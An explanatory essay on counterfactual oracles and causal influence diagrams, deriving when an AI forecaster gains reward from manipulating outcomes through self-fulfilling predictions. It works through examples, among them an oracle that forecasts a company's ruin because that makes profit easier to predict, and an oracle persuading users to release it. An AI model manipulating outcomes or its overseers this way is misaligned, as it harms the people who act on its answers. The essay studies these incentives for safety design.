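# Analysing counterfactual oracles with causal influence diagrams, and why nothing may influence the erasure

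## What a counterfactual oracle is, and how causal influence diagrams work

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, such as how a company will fare next year. Researchers have long proposed oracles as a comparatively safe way to use a very capable AI, since such a system has few ways of acting on the world. An oracle can still affect the world through its answers, because people act on them.

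Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use a bankruptcy example to illustrate the problem. Suppose an oracle with a good record forecasts that a firm will go bankrupt within a week. Investors hear of the forecast and lose confidence, the firm can no longer borrow, and it fails. If the oracle is rewarded for accuracy, it receives the full reward even if the firm was sound before the forecast. Rewarding accuracy therefore also rewards self-fulfilling forecasts, and the score alone doesn't show which forecasts were self-fulfilling.

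The effect is much older than AI. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts that he illustrated it with an invented run on a bank. Auditors also forecast bankruptcy when they state in writing that they doubt a firm can stay in business. *Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy* reports that firms with such a warning declared bankruptcy more often than distressed firms without one. The warnings may have caused the extra bankruptcies, or the auditors may have known which firms were in the worst shape. The comparison alone cannot show which.

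An experiment by Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, is cleaner. In each of five rounds, 201 people chose between taking one box and taking two. The experimenters told them that an AI had predicted their choice and that its prediction had determined what was in one of the boxes, but no AI had predicted anything. Each player saw the same prediction in every round, "one box" for some and "both boxes" for the rest. Overall accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2% without any foresight, because the players adapted. Few real forecasts determine payoffs as the prediction did in this game, so the size of the effect will not carry over to markets.

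### The counterfactual oracle

A counterfactual oracle earns a reward for accuracy only when nobody reads its answer. Armstrong proposed the design in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). Armstrong revised the paper with Xavier O'Rorke in 2018, and later authors usually credit both.

An episode begins when someone puts a question, Q, and the oracle produces an answer, A. The question is about some event or quantity in the world, W. A random device then sets the erasure variable, E. With a small probability ε, the erasure rate, E equals 1. In that case the answer never leaves the machine. An automatic system stores it, waits until the value of W is known, and pays the oracle a score S(W, A) that depends on how close the answer came. Otherwise E equals 0: the oracle receives a reward of zero whatever it answered, the episode ends, and only then does the asker see the answer. In one line,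 the reward R is

R = E × S(W, A).

When E = 0, the oracle's last chance of reward is deliberately placed before anyone reads the answer, so the answer's effects on its readers cannot earn it any reward. This assumes the oracle maximises reward within a single episode and is indifferent to later ones, which Armstrong lists among the assumptions. The others are pessimistic on purpose. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, and there is some argument that would persuade its human user to let it out of confinement if it could communicate it.

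The humans must also define W precisely enough that a machine can look up its value without their help. If an answer is erased, the asker must wait until W is settled before asking again, because the forecasts that people read describe what happens after an erasure, including whatever the asker does next.

If all goes well, the asker gets a prediction of what would happen if nobody read the prediction. For the firm in the example, that means whether it would fail without any public forecast of failure. Such a prediction is often useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating forecasts, because they hope to hear of the disaster and then prevent it. But Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who has read the answer is therefore not in the world it describes.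 If a founder asks about her start-up's chances and her investors will see the reply, she learns the chances of a start-up whose investors saw nothing. This objection limits the uses of the answers but does not show that they are manipulative.

The idea remains in use. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes asking a non-agentic AI for probabilities on the assumption that its output is deleted immediately, citing Armstrong and O'Rorke. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) goes further, describing a training process in which the effects of released answers never feed back into training.

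### Proper scoring rules and the company example

The score S must reward honesty, at least when the answer stays hidden. A rule for scoring predictions is proper if stating one's true expectation maximises the expected score, and strictly proper if every other answer gives a lower expected score.

Squared error, with a minus sign so that more is better, is the standard example:

S(W, A) = −(W − A)².

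Suppose the oracle's beliefs about W have mean m and variance v. The expected score of an answer a is then −v − (m − a)². The answer doesn't affect v, and the other term is largest, at zero, when a = m, so the oracle does best by answering m. For example, if a company will earn either 4 or 8 with equal probability, the best answer is the mean, 6, even though the company is certain not to earn 6. Answering 6 scores −4 on average, while answering 8 scores −8. If the score used absolute error instead, every answer from 4 to 8 would do equally well, so the oracle would have no reason to prefer the mean.

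The guarantee holds only if W does not depend on the answer. The calculation above assumed this by keeping m and v fixed while a varied. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, drops the condition and imagines a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a bank run. Because readers react to the forecast, three forecasts come true if published: 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the paper's quadratic score, which is squared error adapted to probabilities, 10% and 90% each earn 0.82 on average and 60% earns 0.52. But announcing that a run is certain earns 0.89, more than any of the honest forecasts, although the announcement brings the real probability only to 94.6%. So a strictly proper rule can favour a false and alarming answer when the public reacts to what is published.

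A simpler reaction will serve for the calculations to come. It comes from an experiment in which Armstrong trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Take one company that earns 6 if the forecast stays hidden. If people read a forecast of a, the company keeps 70% of what it would have earned and gains 60% of what the oracle predicted:

- W = 6 if E = 1;
- W = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6a = 4.2 + 0.6a if E = 0.

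A forecast of 6 is exactly right when hidden. When people read it, profits come to 7.8 and the same forecast is 1.8 too low. A published forecast of zero would drag the company down to 4.2, and one of 10 would lift it to 10.2. (In the experiment profits also vary at random around their mean. Holding the figure at 6 keeps the arithmetic short and changes nothing that matters here.)

### Causal influence diagrams

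Arguments about what an oracle gains from its answers depend on what influences what, so they are easy to get wrong in words. A causal influence diagram shows these influences explicitly. It is a causal graph in which some nodes represent an agent's decisions and others represent what the agent is trying to maximise.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines the diagrams formally. Each is a directed acyclic graph, which means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Decision nodes, usually drawn as squares, stand for what the agent chooses. Reward nodes, which the literature mostly calls utility nodes and draws as diamonds or octagons, stand for what it maximises, and no arrows leave them. All other nodes are chance nodes, which stand for facts about the world produced by a process the agent does not choose. For the oracle, A is a decision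 node, R is the reward node, and Q, W and E are chance nodes.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues give the example of a fitness app that recommends how many calories a user should eat. Its goal is the user's fitness. The right number of calories depends on how physically active the user is, which the app cannot observe, but it has access to a step count.

> physical activity → step count ⇢ calorie recommendation → fitness
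>
> physical activity → fitness

A solid arrow means that one variable directly influences another. The dotted arrow into the decision is an information link, which means the agent knows the step count when it chooses. A decision can depend only on nodes with information links into it. The other nodes come with rules for how they respond to their inputs, but the agent chooses the rule for the decision. The analyst assumes it picks the rule with the highest expected reward.

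That assumption is less psychological than it can sound. A deployed system with frozen parameters usually receives no reward. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) call the agent's utility "a kind of fiction". The fiction is useful if the system behaves as though it were still maximising the reward from training.

A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, such as the one from physical activity through step count and recommendation to fitness. As a rule of thumb, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues suggest that a diagram should have a directed path from X to Y exactly when an outside intervention on X could change Y. For example, shaking the step counter could change the user's fitness, but only by causing the app to give bad advice, so the diagram's only directed path from step count to fitness runs through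 the recommendation. Analysts look for such paths when they ask whether an agent has a control incentive, meaning that it can gain reward by using its decision to influence a given variable.

Most of what a diagram asserts is in its missing arrows. An arrow only allows for a direct influence, and the probabilities that go with the graph determine its strength and sign. By leaving an arrow out, the modeller asserts that there is no direct influence at all. The app's diagram has no arrow from step count to fitness, because the number on a wristband does not in itself make anyone fitter. If a conclusion drawn from a diagram seems doubtful, the missing arrows are the first thing to check.

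Step count and fitness are nevertheless correlated, because physical activity influences both. Physical activity is a shared cause, drawn as one node with arrows to two others. A shared cause produces a correlation even when neither variable influences the other, and it is easy to overlook because the modeller may never have thought of drawing it. A diagram can safely omit many things, such as a node that merely sits between two others, which a single arrow can replace. But it must include a shared cause if omitting it would leave a correlation that the remaining arrows do not explain. The formal definition in *Agent Incentives* gives each node its own background variable, which stands for everything unmodelled that affects the node, and requires these variables to be independent of one another. Anyone who uses the definition therefore assumes that no undrawn cause connects any two nodes.

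### Conditioning and intervening

Because variables can share causes, conditioning on a variable can give a different answer from intervening on it. Conditioning means looking only at the cases in which the variable happened to take a certain value. Intervening means setting it to that value from outside, written do(E = 1). In the diagram, an intervention replaces the node's mechanism with a constant, which removes every arrow into the node but leaves the arrows out of it.

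Conditioning on an auditor's warning selects firms that received one, and those firms may have been weaker to begin with. To isolate the warning's effect, we would have to intervene by assigning warnings to firms regardless of their health.

Medicine has the same problem and a well-known remedy. Suppose half of all patients with a disease have a severe form. A drug raises the recovery rate from 30% to 50% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones, so it helps both groups. Doctors give it to 90% of the severe cases and only 10% of the mild ones. Someone who compares the records finds that 54% of treated patients recovered, against 75% of untreated patients, and concludes that the drug is harmful. But 70% of all patients would have recovered if the doctors had treated everyone, compared with 55% if they had treated no one.

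The discrepancy comes entirely from the mix of patients. Writing z for severity, the two quantities are

P(recovery | drug) = Σ P(recovery | drug, z) × P(z | drug)

P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ P(recovery | drug, z) × P(z),

where each sum runs over severe and mild. They differ only in the last factor. Conditioning uses the share of severe cases among people who got the drug, 90%, and intervening uses the share among all patients, 50%.

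In a randomised trial, a coin flip decides who gets the drug. The flip doesn't depend on severity, so about half of each group is severe, P(z | drug) equals P(z), and the two formulas give the same number. Researchers can then compare the groups directly. In the diagram, the treatment node now has no parents, meaning that no arrows point into it. Intervening on such a node cuts no arrows, so selecting the cases where it has a certain value is equivalent to setting it to that value.

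This holds only if the node has no parents in reality as well as in the diagram. A hospital might give the drug to everyone admitted on a Monday and call that random. Those patients may be sicker than patients who arrive on a Thursday, because some fell ill over the weekend and put off coming in. The day of admission is then connected with both treatment and recovery, so the comparison is misleading again. A modeller could miss this and draw the treatment with no arrows into it, because no doctor picks the patients. So the node must have no parents and share no hidden cause with anything else in the diagram.

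In a counterfactual oracle, erasure has the same role as the coin in the trial. The oracle is scored only on episodes where E = 1, so its score measures accuracy about W conditional on E = 1. The asker wants to know about W under do(E = 1), where an outside intervention hides the answer and changes nothing else. If a fair random draw sets E, the conditional and interventional quantities are the same, and for the company both equal 6. If the machine erased answers mostly in bad years for business, profits in the scored episodes would be below 6, and the oracle would learn to forecast those lower profits instead.

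## Drawing an ordinary oracle and finding its control incentive

An ordinary oracle has no erasure. People read every answer, and every answer earns a score. The diagram has four nodes and five arrows:

> Q ⇢ A → W → R
>
> A → R
>
> Q → R

The arrow from Q to A is dotted because the oracle knows the question when it answers. A has an arrow into W because people act on what they read, as the investors did in the bankruptcy example. W and A both have arrows into R because the score compares the answer with what happened. Q also has an arrow into R because the scorer has to know which company's figure to check the answer against.

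W must be something the scorer can observe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, point out that developers cannot give feedback that depends directly on facts hidden from them. Suppose the question is about a company's financial health, but the scorer sees only its published accounts. Then the diagram needs a separate node for the accounts, between health and reward, and the oracle could gain from an answer that changed only the accounts.

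The diagram has no arrow from W to A because the oracle answers before the outcome is settled. It has no arrow from Q to W because it assumes that asking a question doesn't affect the outcome. That could be wrong, since a rumour that someone has asked about a bank's survival might frighten its depositors. Q and W may also share a cause, because people tend to ask about companies that already look weak. Omitting these links between Q and W doesn't affect the result below, which depends only on paths leading out of A.

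### What counts as a control incentive

*Agent Incentives* defines an instrumental control incentive by comparing two expected rewards. Take a question q and some variable X in the diagram. The oracle has a control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy,

E(R with X set to X(a′) | q) ≠ E(R | q)

for some alternative answer a′. A policy is a rule for choosing answers, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected reward. X(a′) is the value X would have had if the oracle had answered a′. The words "for some alternative answer" come from Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, one of two earlier papers that *Agent Incentives* combines.

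The left-hand side is a nested counterfactual, one what-if inside another. To work it out:

1. Let the oracle give its best answer.
2. Imagine that it had answered a′ instead, with all background circumstances the same, and write down the value X would have taken.
3. Go back to the first case, keep the best answer in place, change X to the value written down, and work out the reward.

The alternative answer can then affect the reward only through X. If the reward changes, the oracle's influence on X affects its score.

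This takes numbers, which an analyst often doesn't have. *Agent Incentives* therefore proves a criterion that needs only the diagram: a control incentive on X is possible if and only if a directed path from the decision to the reward passes through X.

Half of this result is soundness, meaning that without such a path there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are. If no path leads from the decision to X, a different answer would have left X unchanged, so step 3 changes nothing. If no path leads from X to the reward, step 3 changes X but not the reward. In both cases the two expectations are equal, so there is no incentive.

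The other half, completeness, means that whenever there is a path, some choice of numbers produces the incentive. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, proves this with an example in which the decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and everything else is zero. The best decision is 1, which earns a reward of 1. If X is replaced with the value it would have had under a decision of 0, the reward drops to 0. So no test based on the diagram alone could correctly rule out more incentives.

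But a path does not show that the incentive exists in a particular case. Suppose the question is whether a company will make any profit, and the oracle scores 1 for a correct answer. Publishing "no" would cut the profit from 6 to 2. The answer influences the profit, which determines the score, but "yes" is correct in both cases, so the oracle has no control incentive on profit. Carey notes that nobody has established how often the incentive is present when the diagram allows it.

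The 2021 form of the test is still in use. *MONA* (2025) applies it to a training method that makes an agent short-sighted, and shows that the agent has no control incentive over states of the world beyond the current step.

The ordinary oracle's diagram contains the path A → W → R, so it allows a control incentive on the outcome W. Whether there is one depends on the specific probabilities and rewards.

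### The forecast that makes itself true

Take the company that earns 6 if nobody sees a forecast and 4.2 + 0.6a if people read a forecast of a. The ordinary oracle's forecasts are always read, so under squared error its reward is

R = −(W − A)² = −(4.2 + 0.6A − A)² = −(4.2 − 0.4A)².

This is never positive, and it is zero only when 0.4A = 4.2, so the best answer is 10.5.

| Published forecast | Profit that follows | Score |
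|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | −17.64 |
| 6 | 7.8 | −3.24 |
| 10 | 10.2 | −0.04 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 12 | 11.4 | −0.36 |

The company would have earned 6 if left alone. It earns 10.5 because the oracle predicted 10.5.

The oracle's best answer is 10.5, which leads to a profit of 10.5 and a reward of 0. If it had answered 6, profit would have been 7.8. If the answer stays at 10.5 but profit is set to 7.8, the reward falls to −7.29. The two rewards differ, which confirms that the oracle has a control incentive on W under the definition.

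The forecast of 10.5 is hardly a lie, since it is the only one that comes true when published, and the company's owners would be delighted with it. But the oracle's reward doesn't depend on what is good for the owners. Suppose that any forecast below 1 makes the lenders call in their loans, which leaves profit at exactly 0. For other forecasts, profit follows the old formula on average, but varies randomly with a variance of 4. A forecast of 10.5 is now right only on average and scores −4 on average, while a forecast of 0 is always exactly right and scores 0. The oracle therefore does best by forecasting 0 and ruining the company, because this makes profit easier to predict.

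The diagram is the same in both versions. It would also be the same if readers hardly reacted and profit were 6 + 0.01a. The best answer would then be about 6.06, and there would be no cause for concern.

### Benefiting from control without having it

The 2019 paper by Everitt, Ortega and colleagues used a broader concept, the intervention incentive. An agent has an intervention incentive on X if some way of controlling X would raise its best expected reward, whether or not the agent can control X itself. The graphical test removes information links that carry no useful information for the agent, then checks for a directed path from X to the reward. This test is looser because the path doesn't have to start at the decision.

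Carey and colleagues object that this overstates what drives an agent's behaviour. For example, a chess program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even when no move could cause it.

In the oracle's diagram, W has both an intervention incentive and a control incentive, but Q has only an intervention incentive. The oracle would benefit from controlling Q because it would score better on easy questions. It has no control incentive on Q because no path leads from A to Q, since an answer cannot change the question it responds to.

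The older concept, the intervention incentive, is still useful because diagrams can be wrong. It shows where an overlooked arrow would matter. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues mention a Super Mario game in which the right sequence of moves makes the machine run arbitrary code, a way to affect the score that few designers would have included in a diagram. Similarly, if an oracle's reward covered many questions in a row, the oracle could gain from answers that led people to ask easier ones. There would then be a path from A to Q that the diagram lacks.

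The change of concept also explains a difference in wording. In the 2019 paper, an oracle whose answer stays hidden has the incentive to influence the world but not the ability. Under the 2021 definition, such an oracle has no control incentive because it lacks the ability.

### Supervised learning

In ordinary supervised learning, a system learns from examples that come with the correct answers, or labels. An image classifier that guesses "cat" does not turn the animal in the photograph into a cat. As Everitt, Kumar and colleagues explain, the labels come from a process that the system's answers don't affect, so the arrow from A to W is absent:

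> Q ⇢ A → R ← W
>
> Q → R

W still influences the reward, but no path from A passes through it, so soundness rules out a control incentive on W. A system that learned from the company's profits in years without forecasts would do best by answering 6.

Which diagram applies depends on where the labels come from, not on the learning algorithm, so the analyst has to find out their source. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues describe a stock-price predictor whose labels come from the market after people have traded on its predictions. It may use the same code as the image classifier, but its diagram has the arrow from A to W that the classifier's lacks, which gives it an incentive to make its predictions come true.

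The choice of question can sometimes remove the arrow. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, advise that if people are going to read an oracle's answers, they should ask about things that don't depend on the answer being known. The date of the next solar eclipse is safe in this respect. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

A forecaster can affect the outcome it predicts even without a control incentive. A system trained on years without published forecasts publishes 6, and profit comes to 7.8. If its developers retrain it each year on the latest profit, and the company is otherwise unchanged, it publishes 7.8, then 8.88, then about 9.53, approaching the self-fulfilling value of 10.5. The labels are fixed before each round of training, so the system never gains by influencing them.

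Removing the arrow does not guarantee honesty either. Friedl and colleagues study a weather reporter whose reward depends on the question, its answer and the recorded measurements, with no arrow from the answer to the measurements. They prove that training based only on feedback about a system's behaviour cannot ensure that the system is honest, even if the feedback is always correct. The system may learn to give whatever answer its evaluators would mark as true. This matches the honest answer during training, but can differ from it on questions the evaluators cannot check.

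### Refinements since 2021

Carey adds the impact incentive to cover effects like the rise from 6 to 7.8. An agent has an impact incentive on X if every optimal policy moves X away from its value under some baseline policy, even if the change does not increase the agent's reward. The graphical test checks only whether X and the reward are both downstream of the decision. A deployed forecaster can pass the control test for W and fail this one, so an analyst who cares about side effects should run both.

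Under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intends an outcome if some other policy would have served the agent just as well had that outcome been guaranteed. For example, a recommender system shows addictive videos in order to keep a user watching if it would have no reason to show them once the user was certain to watch. Carey adds a reverse test, which is whether the chosen policy would do as badly as an alternative if it lost its influence over the outcome. Both kinds of intention have the same graphical criterion as the control incentive, so the diagram of the ordinary oracle allows them too.

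With the company's numbers, however, the two tests give different results. If a profit of 10.5 is guaranteed, 10.5 is still the only answer with a perfect score, so by the 2024 definition the oracle does not intend to bring about that profit. Carey's reverse test holds profit at 7.8, the level a forecast of 6 would have produced. The answer 10.5 then scores −7.29, worse than the −3.24 that a forecast of 6 would have earned, so by this test the oracle does intend to influence profit. A control incentive on W is therefore weaker evidence of a plan to raise profits than it may sound, though it does show that the oracle's score depends on its influence.

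A more serious difficulty is that the result depends on which node the analyst draws as the reward. Carey's example is a learning agent that estimates how much reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the reward node is the actual reward, the agent has a control incentive on the future state of its environment. Using the agent's own estimate as the reward node instead removes the path through the future state, and therefore the incentive, even though the agent is physically the same.

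Suppose an oracle has learned from experience what score each published forecast of the company's profit tends to earn, and always publishes the forecast with the highest estimated score. If the diagram uses that estimate as the reward, no path runs from the answer through the outcome to the reward, so the test finds no control incentive on W. But the oracle still publishes 10.5. To avoid this mistake, the analyst has to draw R as the score that shaped the oracle in training, and include whatever influenced that score.

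## Adding the erasure variable and deriving the honest answer

A designer turns the ordinary oracle into a counterfactual one by adding a random device that decides whether anyone reads the answer. In the diagram, this adds one node, the erasure variable E, and two arrows:

> Q ⇢ A → W → R
>
> A → R
>
> Q → R
>
> E → W
>
> E → R

E has an arrow into W because what happens depends on whether people read the oracle's answer, and an arrow into R because the oracle is scored only when its answer is hidden. No arrow points into E, just as nothing influences the coin flip in a randomised trial. There is no information link from E to A, because the oracle must answer without knowing whether anyone will read it.

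For the company in the running example, W is 6 if E = 1 and 4.2 + 0.6A if E = 0, while R is −(W − A)² if E = 1 and zero if E = 0.

### Why the path test does not clear the design

By the graphical criterion, a control incentive on W is possible if a directed path leads from A through W to R. Adding the erasure variable does not remove the path A → W → R, so by that criterion alone the counterfactual oracle looks no safer than the ordinary one.

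This verdict is correct given only the diagram. Suppose the operators of another machine leak every hidden answer to the press. The machine still gives a score only when E = 1, but profit is now 4.2 + 0.6A for both values of E. The expected reward of an answer a is −ε(4.2 − 0.4a)², so the best answer is 10.5, the same self-fulfilling forecast as before. The leaky machine has the same diagram as the working oracle, because an arrow only allows an influence and does not fix its form. A test that uses only the diagram therefore cannot clear the working oracle without also clearing the leaky machine.

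The two machines differ in when their arrows operate. In the working oracle:

| Arrow | Answer read (E = 0) | Answer hidden (E = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A → W | operates | does not operate |
| W → R | does not operate | operates |
| A → R and Q → R | do not operate | operate |

The answer can influence the outcome only in episodes where the outcome cannot influence the reward. The path A → W → R is therefore not complete in any episode, but an ordinary diagram cannot express this. It can encode only independences that hold in all circumstances, as *Labeled Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2013) explains. *Agent Incentives* lists a similar problem among its method's limits, saying that causal diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that change.

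Medical statisticians meet the same difficulty when patients drop out of a study. How ill a patient is at the first visit may influence whether the study gets a second measurement. But if the patient has already left for good before the first visit, the second measurement will be missing however ill the patient is. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define this kind of inactive arrow in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*. An arrow from X to Y is inactive in a given context if, among the values possible in that context, changing X never changes Y while Y's other inputs stay the same. The definition concerns the mechanism that produces Y, so X and Y may still be correlated for other reasons. It applies only to contexts that have some chance of occurring.

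Independence within a context first appeared in research on influence diagrams in 1993, according to *Exploiting Contextual Independence In Probabilistic Inference*. In 1996, Boutilier and colleagues gave a graphical test for it in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*. The test deletes the arrows that have no effect in the context of interest, then applies the usual test for independence to what remains. *Identifying Causal Effects via Context-specific Independence Relations* (2020) instead keeps a single diagram and labels each arrow with the contexts in which it vanishes. In the oracle's diagram, the arrow A → W would be labelled E = 1, and the arrows into R from W, A and Q would be labelled E = 0.

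These results concern statistical independence, but the control-incentive criterion is a theorem about diagrams without labels, so deleting arrows from the oracle's diagram needs a separate justification. Two papers from 2019 show different ways to draw the situation without the path.

### Read mode and reward mode

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues draw one diagram for each result of the coin toss. If people are going to read the answer, the oracle is in read mode. Its reward is always zero, so no arrows lead into R:

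> Q ⇢ A → W
>
> R

If the answer stays hidden, the oracle is in reward mode. The outcome now affects the score, but the answer has no arrow into the outcome:

> Q ⇢ A → R ← W
>
> Q → R

Neither diagram has a path from A through W to R. In read mode, the oracle can influence the outcome but gains nothing by doing so. A more convenient outcome would benefit it only in reward mode, where it can't influence the outcome.

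The reward-mode diagram is identical to the diagram of supervised learning. But the designers of an image classifier start with labels that its guesses did not affect, whereas the oracle's designers can get such labels only by keeping some forecasts secret.

This remedy has a gap because each diagram holds E at one value, so neither can show what influences E. If the oracle could phrase its answers in a way that made the machine less likely to hide them, the two diagrams would look the same and both would still pass the test. Splitting the analysis by mode is therefore sound only if the answer cannot influence which mode applies. The five-node diagram shows this assumption by having no arrow from A to E.

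### The twin network

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues represent two worlds in a single diagram. Heckerman and Shachter noted in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995) that an ordinary influence diagram is adequate for making decisions but not for answering counterfactual questions, which compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A twin network, which Balke and Pearl introduced in 1994, shows both outcomes. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) describes how to build one. The modeller copies the causal model, marks the copied nodes with a star, and links the copy to the original through the background causes they share.

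The background causes, U, are everything other than forecasts that affects the company's profits, such as the quality of its products and the state of the economy. W is the company's profit in the actual world, where people read the forecast, and W* is its profit in the counterfactual world, where an outside intervention hides the forecast. W and W* are correlated because a recession would reduce both.

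The question and the answer don't need copies. Hiding the answer changes neither the question nor what the oracle replies, so each has the same value in both worlds. Shpitser and Pearl, in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, give the general rule: two nodes are the same variable if they have the same mechanism, the same background causes and the same inputs. In the notation used for the earlier diagrams, the result is:

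> Q ⇢ A → W ← U → W* → R
>
> A → R
>
> Q → R

The reward now depends on the world in which nobody reads the answer. A has arrows only to W and R, and W has no outgoing arrows. No directed path from A reaches R through W or W*, so the graphical criterion rules out a control incentive on the outcome in either world, whatever the model's numerical values.

The analysis depends heavily on the missing arrow from A to W*. A mechanical copy of the five-node model would include it, because that model has an arrow from A to W. The modeller removes it, reasoning that nobody in the second world reads the answer. The claim that hidden answers have no effects is therefore an assumption of the twin network, which provides no evidence for it.

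W* is the profit the company would make if nobody read the forecast. The designers can't observe it once people have read the forecast, so they can't base the reward on it in every episode. Random erasure solves this problem. When the machine hides the forecast, the actual profit, W, equals W*. These episodes give the designers a sample of W*, which they use to score the oracle.

Neither 2019 paper states when the scored episodes are a representative sample, but the condition follows from adding E to the twin network. The reward is E × S(W, A), which equals E × S(W*, A) because W equals W* whenever E = 1. If E is independent of W*, the average reward is ε times the average of S(W*, A), so the oracle trained with a coin has the same best answer as the oracle in the twin network. If E is correlated with W*, the scored episodes are unrepresentative.

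*Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) uses twin networks for the same kind of check in experiments, where whatever selects people into the sample may be correlated with how they would have responded. In the oracle's case, E is connected with W* only through W, which both E and U influence. This connection is harmless because a common effect alone does not make two variables correlated. A shared cause of E and U would be a problem because it could make E correlated with W*.

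### Deriving the best answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke derive the oracle's best answer in a few lines. The derivation below uses smaller steps to make it easier to see where each assumption enters. I write 𝔼 for expected value, to distinguish it from the erasure variable E, and do(a) means that the oracle gives the answer a.

**Step 1.** The reward is zero unless E = 1, so the expected reward of an answer is the chance that the machine hides it times the average score it earns when hidden:

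𝔼[R | do(a), q] = P(E = 1 | do(a), q) × 𝔼[S(W, a) | E = 1, do(a), q].

This holds for any erasure mechanism, including a badly flawed one.

**Step 2.** E has no parents, so neither the question nor the answer affects the chance of erasure. The first factor is simply ε:

𝔼[R | do(a), q] = ε × 𝔼[S(W, a) | E = 1, do(a), q].

Multiplying every answer's score by the same positive number does not change which answer scores highest, so the best answer is the same whether the machine hides one answer in two or one in ten thousand. But if ε were zero, every answer would score zero and no answer would be better than any other.

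**Step 3.** Nobody reads a hidden answer, so it has no effect on the outcome. In the hidden episodes, W has the same distribution whatever the oracle says:

P(W | E = 1, do(a), q) = P(W | E = 1, q).

This restores the condition that proper scoring rules require and that published forecasts violate.

**Step 4.** Under a proper scoring rule, the best answer is therefore the average outcome in the hidden episodes:

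best answer = 𝔼[W | E = 1, q].

Armstrong and O'Rourke stop here and describe the result as the expected value in a counterfactual world where nobody ever saw the prediction. That description needs one more step, because the episodes in which the machine happened to hide the answer might differ from other episodes in ways that affect the outcome.

**Step 5.** Let u stand for a particular set of background circumstances, and W(u) for the outcome they produce when the answer is hidden. Then

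𝔼[W | E = 1, q] = Σ W(u) × P(u | E = 1, q)

𝔼[W | do(E = 1), q] = Σ W(u) × P(u | q).

As in the drug example, the two formulas differ only in the last factor. If the erasure shares no cause with the outcome, the circumstances in hidden episodes are the same mix as in all episodes, so the two factors are equal and

best answer = 𝔼[W | do(E = 1), q].

This is the expected outcome in the unread world. For the company it is 6, as the following figures confirm for an erasure rate of 1 in 100:

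| Forecast | Score if hidden | Expected reward | Score of an ordinary oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −36 | −0.36 | −17.64 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | −3.24 |
| 10 | −16 | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| 10.5 | −20.25 | −0.2025 | 0 |

The design also removes the ordinary oracle's incentive to ruin the company by frightening its lenders, because the lenders never see the forecasts that are scored. If the company's profit averages 6 with a variance of 4 when no forecast is published, a counterfactual oracle scores −4 on average for a forecast of 6 and −40 for a forecast of 0.

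### How the scoring rule and the question affect the answer

Every strictly proper rule for expected values leads the counterfactual oracle to the same answer, but an ordinary oracle's forecast can depend heavily on the rule. Armstrong and O'Rourke treat −(W − A)² and 2AW − A² as equivalent, since they differ only by W², which the oracle cannot influence. This is right when the answer is hidden, and a forecast of 6 then maximises the expected reward under both rules. But a published forecast does influence W². If publishing a forecast a makes profit 4.2 + 0.6a, the second rule gives a reward of 8.4a + 0.2a². This grows without limit as the forecast rises, so an ordinary oracle would announce the largest profit it could express.

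Scoring rules that are not proper for expected values can still produce other kinds of honest answers. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues reward their oracle with 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, so its best answer is the most likely outcome. If profit has a 60% chance of being 4 and a 40% chance of being 8, this oracle answers 4, whereas an oracle scored by squared error would answer 5.6.

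Designers can also ask several questions under one coin toss and add up the scores, as Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest. When the answers stay hidden, each one affects only its own score, so the oracle still does best by giving the expected outcome for every question.

Whoever sets the question also has to plan for what happens if the answer is erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if someone still tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. If the doctors abandon the treatment because they have no forecast, there is no result to score the answer against.

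### Checking the definition of a control incentive

The derivation identifies the best answer, but it does not by itself show that the oracle has no control incentive on the outcome. The graphical criterion cannot settle this for the five-node diagram, so the analyst has to apply the definition of a control incentive directly. The two 2019 papers predate that definition, and *Agent Incentives* does not apply it to this oracle, but the calculation is short.

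The test is again whether changing the outcome to W(a′), the outcome of some alternative answer, changes the expected reward. Carey and colleagues apply this test only to questions that could come up. Showing that the change never affects the expected reward is enough to rule out an incentive.

Suppose that the oracle answers a in a given episode. If it had answered a′ in the same background circumstances, the coin would have landed the same way, because the answer doesn't influence E.

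- If E = 1, nobody reads either answer, so the outcome is the same. Replacing W with W(a′) replaces it with itself.
- If E = 0, the outcome may be different, but the reward is zero in any case.

The reward is unchanged in every episode, so its average is too. The oracle has no control incentive on W for any question or any policy, optimal or not.

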